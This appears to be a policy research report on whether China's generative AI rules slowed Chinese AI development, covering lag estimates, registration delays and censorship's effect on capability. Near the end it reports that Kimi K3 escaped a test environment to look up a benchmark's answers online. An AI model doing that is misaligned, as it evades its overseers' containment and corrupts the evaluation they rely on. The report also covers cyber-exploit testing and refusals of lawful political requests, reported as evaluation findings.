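One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results in the table come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the American average on ExploitBench, which comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,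 study shows* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Refusals do not explain the difference, because the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results are preliminary, and the testers could run only some of their usual tests on K3.

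Such a wide gap in scores can still correspond to a lag of only a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that British testers had seen. A Chinese developer six months behind would have had models in July comparable to American models from January, before those jumps.

The British estimates of the lag fit this explanation. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Kimi K3.1 Pro later made the jump as well, even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. In UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi matched the Anthropic model on three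 new simulated networks, four months after that model's release in June 2026. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

### Has the lag shrunk since August 2023?

The lag is clearly shorter than it was in the first year of the Interim Measures, but it has not shrunk steadily. The table gives the main estimates in order. They come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

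| Date | Chinese model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to surpass GPT-4 | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| December 2025 | Best Chinese model | About 8 months | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | About 5 months | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
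| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |

The lag grew at first. When the Interim Measures took effect, GPT-4 was five months old and no Chinese model had matched it. A Chinese model surpassed it nine months later, when GPT-4 was 14 months old. This growth in the lag is poor evidence that the rules did harm, because GPT-4 was a large advance and the lag would have grown every day until a Chinese model matched it, with or without the rules.

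The lag shrank most between May 2024 and January 2025, from 14 months to about four. American models then regained some of their lead during 2025. Epoch's measure of the lag was back up to about eight months by December, and the American lead on Arena grew from five points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model from August.

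In 2026 the lag shrank again on the measures used by CAISI and Raschka, but other comparisons suggest little lasting change. Epoch AI estimated the lag for open-weight models at three months in the autumn of 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to three in October, as 佘 reported. Almost the whole gain had disappeared six weeks later, in early December, when Kimi was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

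Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain these swings as a cycle. An American laboratory finds a better way to train models and jumps ahead, then other companies work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras, in which progress came first from larger models, then from reasoning, then from agents that carry out long tasks. In each era after the first, open-weight models matched that era's first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before. That would mean the lag is still shrinking overall, despite the swings. But three eras provide only two such comparisons, and the analysts chose which models and benchmarks represented each era.

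Mozilla's data also suggest that open-weight models are gaining on closed ones. The length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. The rapid American releases of September and October 2026 are a good reason not to rely on that projection.

Even the best of these measures are too imprecise to detect a moderate slowdown. Rules that cut Chinese developers' rate of progress by a tenth would have added about four months to the lag between August 2023 and November 2026, but estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone differ by six months. A large slowdown relative to the United States would be hard to miss. If Chinese developers had advanced at half the American pace after R1, the lag would have grown by about 11 months by November 2026, to well over a year.

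## Did the rules delay AI products in China?

The rules delayed AI products, most of all in 2023, when leading Chinese chatbots stayed closed to the general public for four to five and a half months. Developers kept training during the wait, and some published model weights. The delay has since almost vanished for new versions of established chatbots, but Apple has waited two years to bring its AI features to Chinese iPhones.

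### The waiting lists of 2023

Baidu presented Ernie Bot, China's first prominent answer to ChatGPT, on March 16, 2023. Only invited users could try it, though businesses could apply for access through Baidu's cloud service. The CAC published draft rules on April 11 and the final Interim Measures on July 13. The Measures took effect on August 15. On August 31, Baidu and several competitors opened their chatbots to everyone because the CAC had approved a first group of chatbots.

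| Chatbot | First shown or tested | Open to everyone | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Ernie Bot | March 16 | August 31 | 168 days |
| Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen | April 7 | September 13 | 159 days |
| SenseTime's SenseChat | April 10 | August 31 | 143 days |
| iFlytek's Spark | May 6 | September 5 | 122 days |

Official review under the new rules could have taken at most 16 days of this time, because the first approvals came 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. Baidu spent the other 152 days waiting for the government to write the rules and bring them into force. Moonshot AI, which arrived later, waited only 38 days between introducing its Kimi chatbot on October 9 and opening it to everyone on November 16.

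Baidu might have kept a waiting list for a while even without the rules. Google, which needed no licence, opened its Bard chatbot to a limited number of people on March 21, 2023, and dropped the waiting list in most countries 50 days later, on May 10. If Baidu would have moved at the same speed without the rules, they delayed Ernie Bot by about 118 days. This estimate is rough because Baidu may have been less ready than Google. Baidu's March presentation used recorded demonstrations instead of live ones.

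Baidu's engineers kept working while the public waited for Ernie Bot. In June, the company announced a stronger model, Ernie 3.5, and put it into the version of the chatbot that invited users were testing.

The wait may still have slowed development a little. When Ernie Bot opened to the public, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said users' feedback would help the company improve its models faster. Baidu reported that users asked more than 33 million questions in the first 24 hours. A company with a few invited testers learns much less about what people ask and where its model fails. However, Baidu did not lose Chinese users to ChatGPT during the wait, because OpenAI did not offer it in China.

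### Business customers instead of the public

Some companies avoided the wait by selling to businesses. In Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (May 2023), Helen Toner predicted that the rules would make Chinese companies "lean into B2B applications with more limited use cases", because models for such applications are easier to train and to keep within strict limits. She also thought China would struggle to "push the frontier of the field forward".

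The first prediction fits what several large companies did that summer. Tencent offered businesses industry-specific models in June but did not present its general-purpose model, Hunyuan, until September. In July, Huawei launched a new version of its Pangu models for customers such as mines, banks and weather forecasters, and said Pangu was for work rather than writing poems.

Companies also had other reasons to prefer business customers. Huawei was building Pangu for industry before ChatGPT existed, and a company that already sells cloud services can earn money more easily from businesses than from a free chatbot. Sheehan's claim that the registration requirements put some companies off public chatbots is plausible for smaller firms, but nobody has counted how many of them would otherwise have built one.

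Toner's second prediction has held up less well, now that Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. Some companies turned to industry, but others still built general-purpose models, and Tencent and Alibaba did both.

### Weights before chatbots

In 2023, three Chinese companies published their models' weights before the CAC approved their chatbots, which suggests that registration did not hold up the models themselves. The table compares the day each company published a model's weights with the day its own chatbot opened to everyone. For the 2023 models, the opening date is close to the registration date, because the companies opened their chatbots as soon as they had approval.

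| Model | Weights published | Available in the company's public chatbot | Chatbot came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's ChatGLM-6B | March 14, 2023 | August 31, 2023 | 170 days later |
| Baichuan-7B | June 15, 2023 | August 31, 2023 | 77 days later |
| Alibaba's Qwen-7B | August 3, 2023 | September 13, 2023 | 41 days later |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | January 20, 2025 | The same day |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 12 days earlier |

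Anyone with a suitable computer could run ChatGLM-6B, a model from Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.ai), almost six months before the public could use the company's chatbot. Registration therefore delayed the app in 2023, but not the release of the model's weights.

The comparison is imperfect because the three models from 2023 were small, with six or seven billion parameters, and the companies ran larger models in their chatbots. The companies could publish a small model without permission, but most of the public could not use their best models until the end of August.

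DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were their companies' best models, and neither shows any sign of a delay between the release of its weights and its arrival in the company's chatbot. Both companies already had public chatbots, so a new version did not necessarily need a new registration. These dates would not show whether a company had delayed both releases while it tested the model in-house.

### More than a thousand registered services

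The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has registered generative AI services at a growing pace. Cui (2025), citing a CAC report, gives totals of 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. The CAC's latest count, published on November 20 in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 by October 31, 2026.

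These are full registrations. An app that only calls an already registered model, for example through a paid connection to Alibaba's Qwen, can use a simpler procedure at the CAC's local office. The last column of the table counts those apps.

| Period | New full registrations | Average per month | Total at the end | Apps with local registration, total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 64 | 16 | 64 | – |
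| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 | 955 |

The pace of registration also rose during 2026. The CAC had registered 796 services by the end of February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026), so it registered 24 a month in January and February. In September and October it registered more than 66 a month.

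A rise in monthly registrations does not prove that the wait got shorter, because the queue may have grown too. Suppose 200 companies are waiting. If officials handle 16 a month, as they did in late 2023, the last company waits more than a year. If they handle 66 a month, it waits about three months, but if the queue has grown to 800, the wait is about a year again. The CAC publishes how many services it has registered but not how many have applied, or when, so outsiders cannot calculate the wait from these figures.

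The delay has clearly shrunk for companies that already have a registered chatbot. A start-up registering its first model today may still wait months, but it should wait less than Baidu did because the rules already exist.

The CAC's higher output suggests that it has more capacity or more practice, since the main demands on a company with its own model are much the same as before. The pass marks have not changed since 2024, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, note that a generative AI product still needs two filings, one for its algorithm and one for the service.

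Companies that build on another company's model face lighter requirements. Local registrations made up 43% of the total in 2025 and 63% in September and October 2026, so many new AI products now reach the Chinese public without a full examination of their own. This helps app makers much more than frontier developers, who need a full registration for the underlying model.

### Apple's two-year wait

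Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for Apple's devices, such as tools that rewrite text or summarise messages. American users got the first features in October 2024. At the beginning of December 2026, only developers could test Apple Intelligence on iPhones in mainland China. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that the public release there is due that month, about 26 months after the American one.

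Apple first needed a Chinese partner, because in the United States Apple Intelligence passes some requests to ChatGPT, which is not registered in China. Apple and Alibaba announced a deal in February 2025, according to The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*, and applied to the CAC in the first months of that year.

The applications then stalled. In June 2025, a Financial Times report excerpted by 9to5Mac cited two people familiar with the matter, who blamed growing geopolitical uncertainty between China and the United States. In March 2026, Apple accidentally switched the features on for some Chinese users. It soon withdrew them and said the launch depended on regulatory approval, according to City News Service's *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official*. Apple evidently had working software by then but no permission to offer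 it.

The CAC registered Apple Intelligence on July 15, 2026, at least 13 months after Apple applied. Apple still could not launch because it also needed permits from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to add Alibaba's models to its phones. Those permits arrived around October, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). The developer test began on November 4.

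The AI rules gave Beijing the power to delay Apple, but they do not easily explain why the delay was so long. Between July 2025 and June 2026, while Apple waited, the CAC cleared almost 500 other generative AI services, raising its total from about 490 to the 988 reported in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) notes that Chinese phone makers had also put AI features into their phones well before Apple could. Trade politics explains this difference better than the content of the tests, which apply to everyone. The timing of Apple's approval, two months after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, also fits this explanation.

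The AI rules may still have contributed to Apple's delay. *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Apple's registration was one of seven the CAC announced that day for AI services that run on the phone itself, and that the others included Huawei's and OPPO's. The CAC's notice for May and June had mentioned no such services. If officials spent the preceding months working out how to examine AI that runs on a phone, the rules caused part of Apple's delay and also held up its Chinese competitors. The Financial Times's sources are anonymous, and neither Apple nor the CAC has explained the delay publicly, so it is impossible to say how many months each cause added.

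The rules also changed the product. MacDailyNews reports that iPhones sold in mainland China will download a content filter and keep the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence even abroad. Requests that the phone cannot handle itself will go to servers in China instead of Apple's own cloud system. *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch leaves out Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant.

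The wait does not seem to have hurt Apple's sales much. MacRumors reports that iPhone shipments in China rose 24.4% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, even though the overall market shrank. Apple's case is also a poor guide to how China treats its own frontier developers. Apple is a foreign company that needed a local partner and a second permit for its hardware, while DeepSeek needed neither to update its chatbot.

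### Penalties after launch

Regulators can still take down a product after it launches. In April 2025, the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and its targets included services offered to the public without registration. By June 20, the CAC had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and penalised more than 3,700 accounts.

At the end of March that year, only 346 services had a full registration, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). The CAC had acted against about ten times as many products as it had fully registered. Many developers had evidently launched products before complying with the rules, if they complied at all. But the 3,500 products also included tools for removing people's clothes from photographs and for imitating their faces or voices. The CAC did not say how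 many of the products were harmless chatbots that only lacked a registration.

The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have let officials fine a company up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,500 at the time. The final version dropped this fine and relies on warnings, orders to suspend a service and the penalties in other laws. Suspension is the greater threat, because it would cost a company with millions of users far more than the fine in the draft.

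Enforcement has grown stricter since the campaign. *China TMT*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, says it "significantly intensified" in the last two months of 2025, but the examples include 73 new service registrations with the CAC, which are approvals rather than penalties. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes tougher enforcement in 2026 and attributes it to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Labelling mostly concerns what a service does with a model's output, so enforcing it should not slow the training of the next model.

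In May 2025, a cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security named 35 apps that had broken the rules on personal data, including two from leading developers, Zhipu's chatbot and Moonshot's Kimi. In July, each company released a new flagship model and published its weights.

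## Did the rules hold back the capability of Chinese models?

A heavily censored model can still be very good at mathematics. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points. In English the figure was 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic the model showed very little censorship. On ordinary tasks, it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 in some subjects and much worse in others.

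| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 93% | 92% |
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 84% | 92% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89% | 90% |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 84% | 87% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 56% | 63% |
| Hacking (Cybench) | 40% | 74% |

Censorship does not easily explain this pattern. The rules mostly restrict political content, yet Kimi came within a point of GPT-5 on general knowledge and was furthest behind in hacking, which the rules barely cover. A small loss in every subject cannot be ruled out, because nobody can test the version of Kimi that Moonshot would have built without the rules.

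DeepSeek's R1 also improved while becoming more censored. The May 2025 version is the most censored Chinese model that CAISI has tested, but it beat the original R1 on seven of CAISI's eight capability tests. However, the extra training could have hidden a small loss of capability from the censorship.

The rules could also have lowered capability in less visible ways, by limiting training data, taking up researchers' time, making models refuse harmless requests, reducing revenue and feedback from users, or leading founders to choose another field.

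### Do refusals spread beyond politics?

Chinese models refuse many political questions that other models answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time.

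The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not refusing everything about China. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Interim Measures. This suggests the rules may have increased refusals, but Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only whether it took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version about China. They also refused some requests that involved only criticising the government, not organising anyone.

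It is less clear whether refusals spread beyond politics. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, and found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger on the political requests. But when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments gave a difference at least as large. The result also disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

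That comparison used harmful requests, so it is weak evidence of how often Chinese models refuse harmless ones. English tests translated into Chinese are a poor substitute, because they can miss the indirect political references that trigger refusals in Chinese, according to *CSSBench* (2026). Developers have a reason to limit refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses more than 5% of the permitted questions fails the registration standard.

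The clearest evidence that political training can damage other skills comes from programming. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks with and without irrelevant details about the customer. Without these details, 19% of R1's code had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27% did.

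CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each wording, so a difference of eight percentage points is only about twice the sampling error. It tried 121 wordings, so the largest differences are probably partly luck. But mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, also made the code significantly less secure, which is harder to attribute to chance.

R1 refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning it in detail. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded weights without an outside filter, so the behaviour came from training. The company suspects that training on Party values taught the model to associate such groups with something bad, but it has no direct evidence. Most programming requests don't mention Falun Gong or Tibet, so the flaw would hardly affect a model's scores on the usual tests.

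Researchers have also looked for damage by removing R1's censorship and testing the model again. They either trained it further on factual answers to forbidden questions or edited the weights most closely linked to censorship. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the altered models refuse fewer political questions and largely keep their reasoning ability and benchmark scores. If political training had suppressed R1's abilities in general, removing it should have raised the scores. However, this test cannot detect a loss caused by gaps in the training data, because removing refusals does not teach the model what it missed.

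### Less data and more paperwork

The rules on training data could do lasting damage, but there is little evidence about their effect. One documented case is Baichuan. Pan and Xu quote a CAC report on its 2025 enforcement campaign, in which the agency said the company had "stopped using questionable data sources" and written strict standards for collecting data from the web. In the quoted passage, the CAC does not name the sources or say whether Baichuan's models got worse.

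Most of what the rules forbid would teach a model little about mathematics or programming. The loss could be larger if companies follow the 5% limit on bad content and discard whole websites because a small part of each is forbidden. A model may also lack information about Chinese politics. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Either missing data or training that discouraged truthful answers could explain this error.

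There seem to be no public figures on how many engineers Chinese developers assign to compliance. The final tests are not the main burden. The registration standard requires minimum samples totaling 4,000 pieces of training data and 1,600 answers. At two minutes each, one employee could review them all in 187 hours, or about five weeks.

The larger costs come from cleaning the data, training the model to refuse the right questions, and updating the keywords every week and the test questions every month. Some of this work needs the same skills as improving the model. A company with thousands of engineers can do this work more easily than a start-up with 50, so the average cost could be low even if the rules are a heavy burden for small teams.

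### Customers, feedback and missing founders

The waiting period in 2023 deprived companies of revenue and user feedback for several months. By 2026, computing capacity rather than permission limited Moonshot's sales. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had earlier said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

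Chinese companies can also learn from users abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which open release brings wide adoption, adoption leads to improvements, and improvements bring more adoption. Developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. Open release replaces only part of the lost feedback, because Alibaba does not see what people type into a copy running on someone else's computer.

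Chinese censorship also protects domestic developers from competition. Zhang recounts that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms, and that Apple later removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. That left more users for approved Chinese services, so censorship could on balance raise revenue, at least for companies with a registered chatbot.

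The loss of founders is the hardest to measure, because companies that were never started have no models to test. Angela Zhang's research on the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 found that unpredictable policy deterred investment in consumer technology and kept new companies out. That crackdown targeted large internet companies, so her research does not show what effect the rules for generative AI had.

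Sheehan describes firms turning to industrial applications, which is more relevant evidence, but does not say how many of them could have built a frontier model. The growing number of registered services shows that companies still enter the market, but most of them are not trying to compete with OpenAI. The total could therefore rise even if the rules had deterred a few unusually talented teams.

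### Why the burden may be lighter than it looks

Zhang argues that the Chinese government controls information strictly because it fears that AI will help citizens organise against it. But it also needs AI for economic growth, surveillance and competition with the United States. The state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict regulation would hurt its interests. The economic slump of 2023 and American restrictions on chips gave it further reasons to be lenient.

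Zhang argues that the Interim Measures helped the industry through the law's "expressive" power, by showing investors and local officials what the central government wanted.

If Zhang is right, models should be restricted where the Party feels threatened and strong elsewhere. CAISI's results for Kimi fit that prediction. So does Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese models' refusals depended most on whether a request involved organising people. The models refused such requests more often even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Zhang's claim that the signal itself helped is weaker. Investors had many other reasons to put money into AI after ChatGPT, and nobody has separated the law's effect from the effect of those reasons.

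The 2023 changes to the Interim Measures show the same priorities. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) says the April draft held training data and outputs to an "effectively impossible standard."

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider must be able to guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
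| Generated content | Content must be true and accurate | The provider must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Within three months, the provider must retrain the model or take similar steps to stop it from producing the content again | The provider must promptly stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities |

A language model chooses words by probability, so no developer can guarantee that everything it writes is true. The final version of the first two clauses requires companies to make an effort, which they can document, rather than achieve a result. The third change is less clearly a concession, because it removed the three-month deadline but also told companies to act promptly and report themselves. Officials relaxed the demands that would have made it impossible to build a chatbot, but kept those that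 protected the Party, including the ban on subversive content and the security assessment before launch.

This is an example of the "small, fast, flexible" method, in which each narrow rule gives regulators experience for the next. The regulation on recommendation algorithms contained demands too vague to enforce, such as promoting "positive energy". But according to Singer and Sheehan, the CAC learned what information was useful to request and what was technically possible by working with companies on that rule and the one on deepfakes.

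The technical standards changed in a similar way. For example, the 2025 rules on data sources left out the earlier ban on blocked information. This flexibility limits the harm a badly drafted rule can do, because the mistake may last only a year or two. It also gives companies that help draft the standards a chance to shape them in their own favour, which may not help a start-up that has no part in the drafting.

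### The cost of rules that may suddenly tighten

This leniency may not last. Emmie Hine, an AI governance researcher, writes for CEPA that the laws are a "hammer" the Party can use whenever it feels threatened. During the 2020–2022 crackdown, officials used a 2008 antitrust law they had not enforced before. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, stopped Ant Group's share sale at the last minute and destroyed much of the private tutoring industry.

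The possibility of a crackdown reduces investment even if the crackdown never happens. Suppose investors want an expected return of 20% a year from an AI company. If there is a 5% chance each year that the government closes the company and they lose everything, it has to return 26% in the years when it survives (1.20 divided by 0.95). Projects that would earn 22% if the company survives no longer get funded. The 5% is illustrative, and the real risk to a leading AI company may be much smaller because Beijing wants it to succeed.

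Success may increase the risk, if Beijing again tightens control when the industry looks strong. But since DeepSeek's breakthrough, China has had a strong AI industry and a weak economy, and Singer and Sheehan think this combination makes Beijing's next move harder to predict. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed open weights for such a capable model, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

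In October 2026, the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that technology already released as open source would be exempt. That reassures developers about their past releases, but they may still be unsure whether the rules would restrict future ones.

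### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data

Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rare measurement of how much a restriction reduces a model's capability. Before releasing it in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the simulated tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company kept general programming skills. It also tested a similar version, without the cuts, on finding and exploiting software flaws.

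| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Similar version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts to the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also put it behind DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten. Even so, they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). A large loss in hacking ability would have been more surprising, because a model that can write and repair code already has many of the skills needed to attack it.

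The programming score does not prove that the cuts were harmless outside hacking, because the model might have scored 66% or 70% without them. Moonshot would have to publish the unfiltered model's programming score for readers to compare the two.

None of the AI regulations in force required Moonshot to remove this material, and the registration standard sets no limit on hacking ability. The closest thing to a rule was the proposed export list, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. The government published it only a week before Moonshot released the model, and public comment was open until November 15, 11 days after the weights came out.

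Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company may also have expected a rule on dangerous capabilities or received private advice from officials, but there is no public evidence of either. Kimi K3 had also drawn attention in August by escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, which gave Moonshot another reason to be careful. The 9.5-point loss therefore shows how much a rule on dangerous capabilities might lower a model's score, but it should not count as an effect of the rules China already has.

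### Would Chinese firms have been further ahead?

Chinese developers have succeeded under the rules, but they might have done even better without them. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones. If Chinese companies would at most have caught up with American ones without the rules, the rules cannot have delayed them by more than that.

By November 2026, the American frontier had advanced for 44 months since GPT-4, and Chinese models were two to eight months behind. If the rules caused that whole gap, they held back 5% to 18% of the progress Chinese models would otherwise have made. This is the upper limit, even counting the damage from lost data, staff time, revenue and founders, unless one of the missing companies would have overtaken the Americans.

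The rules probably held back Chinese models by much less than the upper limit, because other disadvantages must explain part of the lag. Chinese developers have had less compute than their American competitors, and Moonshot's president named compute, not regulation, as the constraint. The evidence sets no lower limit, so the rules may have had no effect, or even helped a little by protecting Chinese companies from foreign competition.

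The ceiling does not apply if China would have taken the lead without its rules. Anyone who believes this would have to explain how Chinese companies could have overtaken better-funded competitors with more chips, but test scores alone cannot rule it out. The ceiling would also be higher if American companies have much stronger unreleased models than Chinese companies do.

A developer could measure part of the loss directly by training the same model twice, once on data filtered for registration and once on unfiltered data, and comparing the two versions' scores in mathematics, science and programming. Moonshot has made a similar comparison for hacking.

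## What other causes could explain the catch-up?

Chinese developers came within months of the American frontier with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Whatever made up for most of that disadvantage could also have hidden a slowdown caused by regulation.

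### Following costs less than leading

AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than for the final training of the models they release. Many experiments fail. Suppose a leading company tries ten ideas at $10 million each and one works. A competitor that learns which one worked can get the same result for $10 million instead of $100 million.

Sometimes knowing that a result is possible is enough for another team to catch up. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that R1 took about a tenth of the compute of o1, although their figure for o1 is largely a guess. Something similar happened in biology with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design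 built its own version within seven months. That version scored 80 on a standard measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half the compute.

Followers also benefit from waiting, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites the usual estimate, a threefold reduction every year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a much faster rate. A critic in the discussion called 60-fold too high and threefold too low, and the discussion also included figures of 16- to 26-fold.

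The estimated catch-up time depends heavily on the rate used. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's model after ln 10 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly reduction in the compute needed | Time to match the leader with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
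| 60-fold | 7 months |

Only the fastest rate produces a lag within the two to eight months that analysts estimated in 2026. But that rate probably includes the effects of some of the other causes below, since companies can also reach a benchmark score cheaply through distillation or by training for the test.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a knowledge test fell 50-fold among the main developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. A follower can therefore reach the leader's earlier level with much less compute than the leader used, but getting ahead still takes a lot of compute.

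Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that developers improve most in the subjects where they trail their competitors. Copying would produce this pattern, but it could also occur without copying, because a weak subject usually leaves more room for easy improvements.

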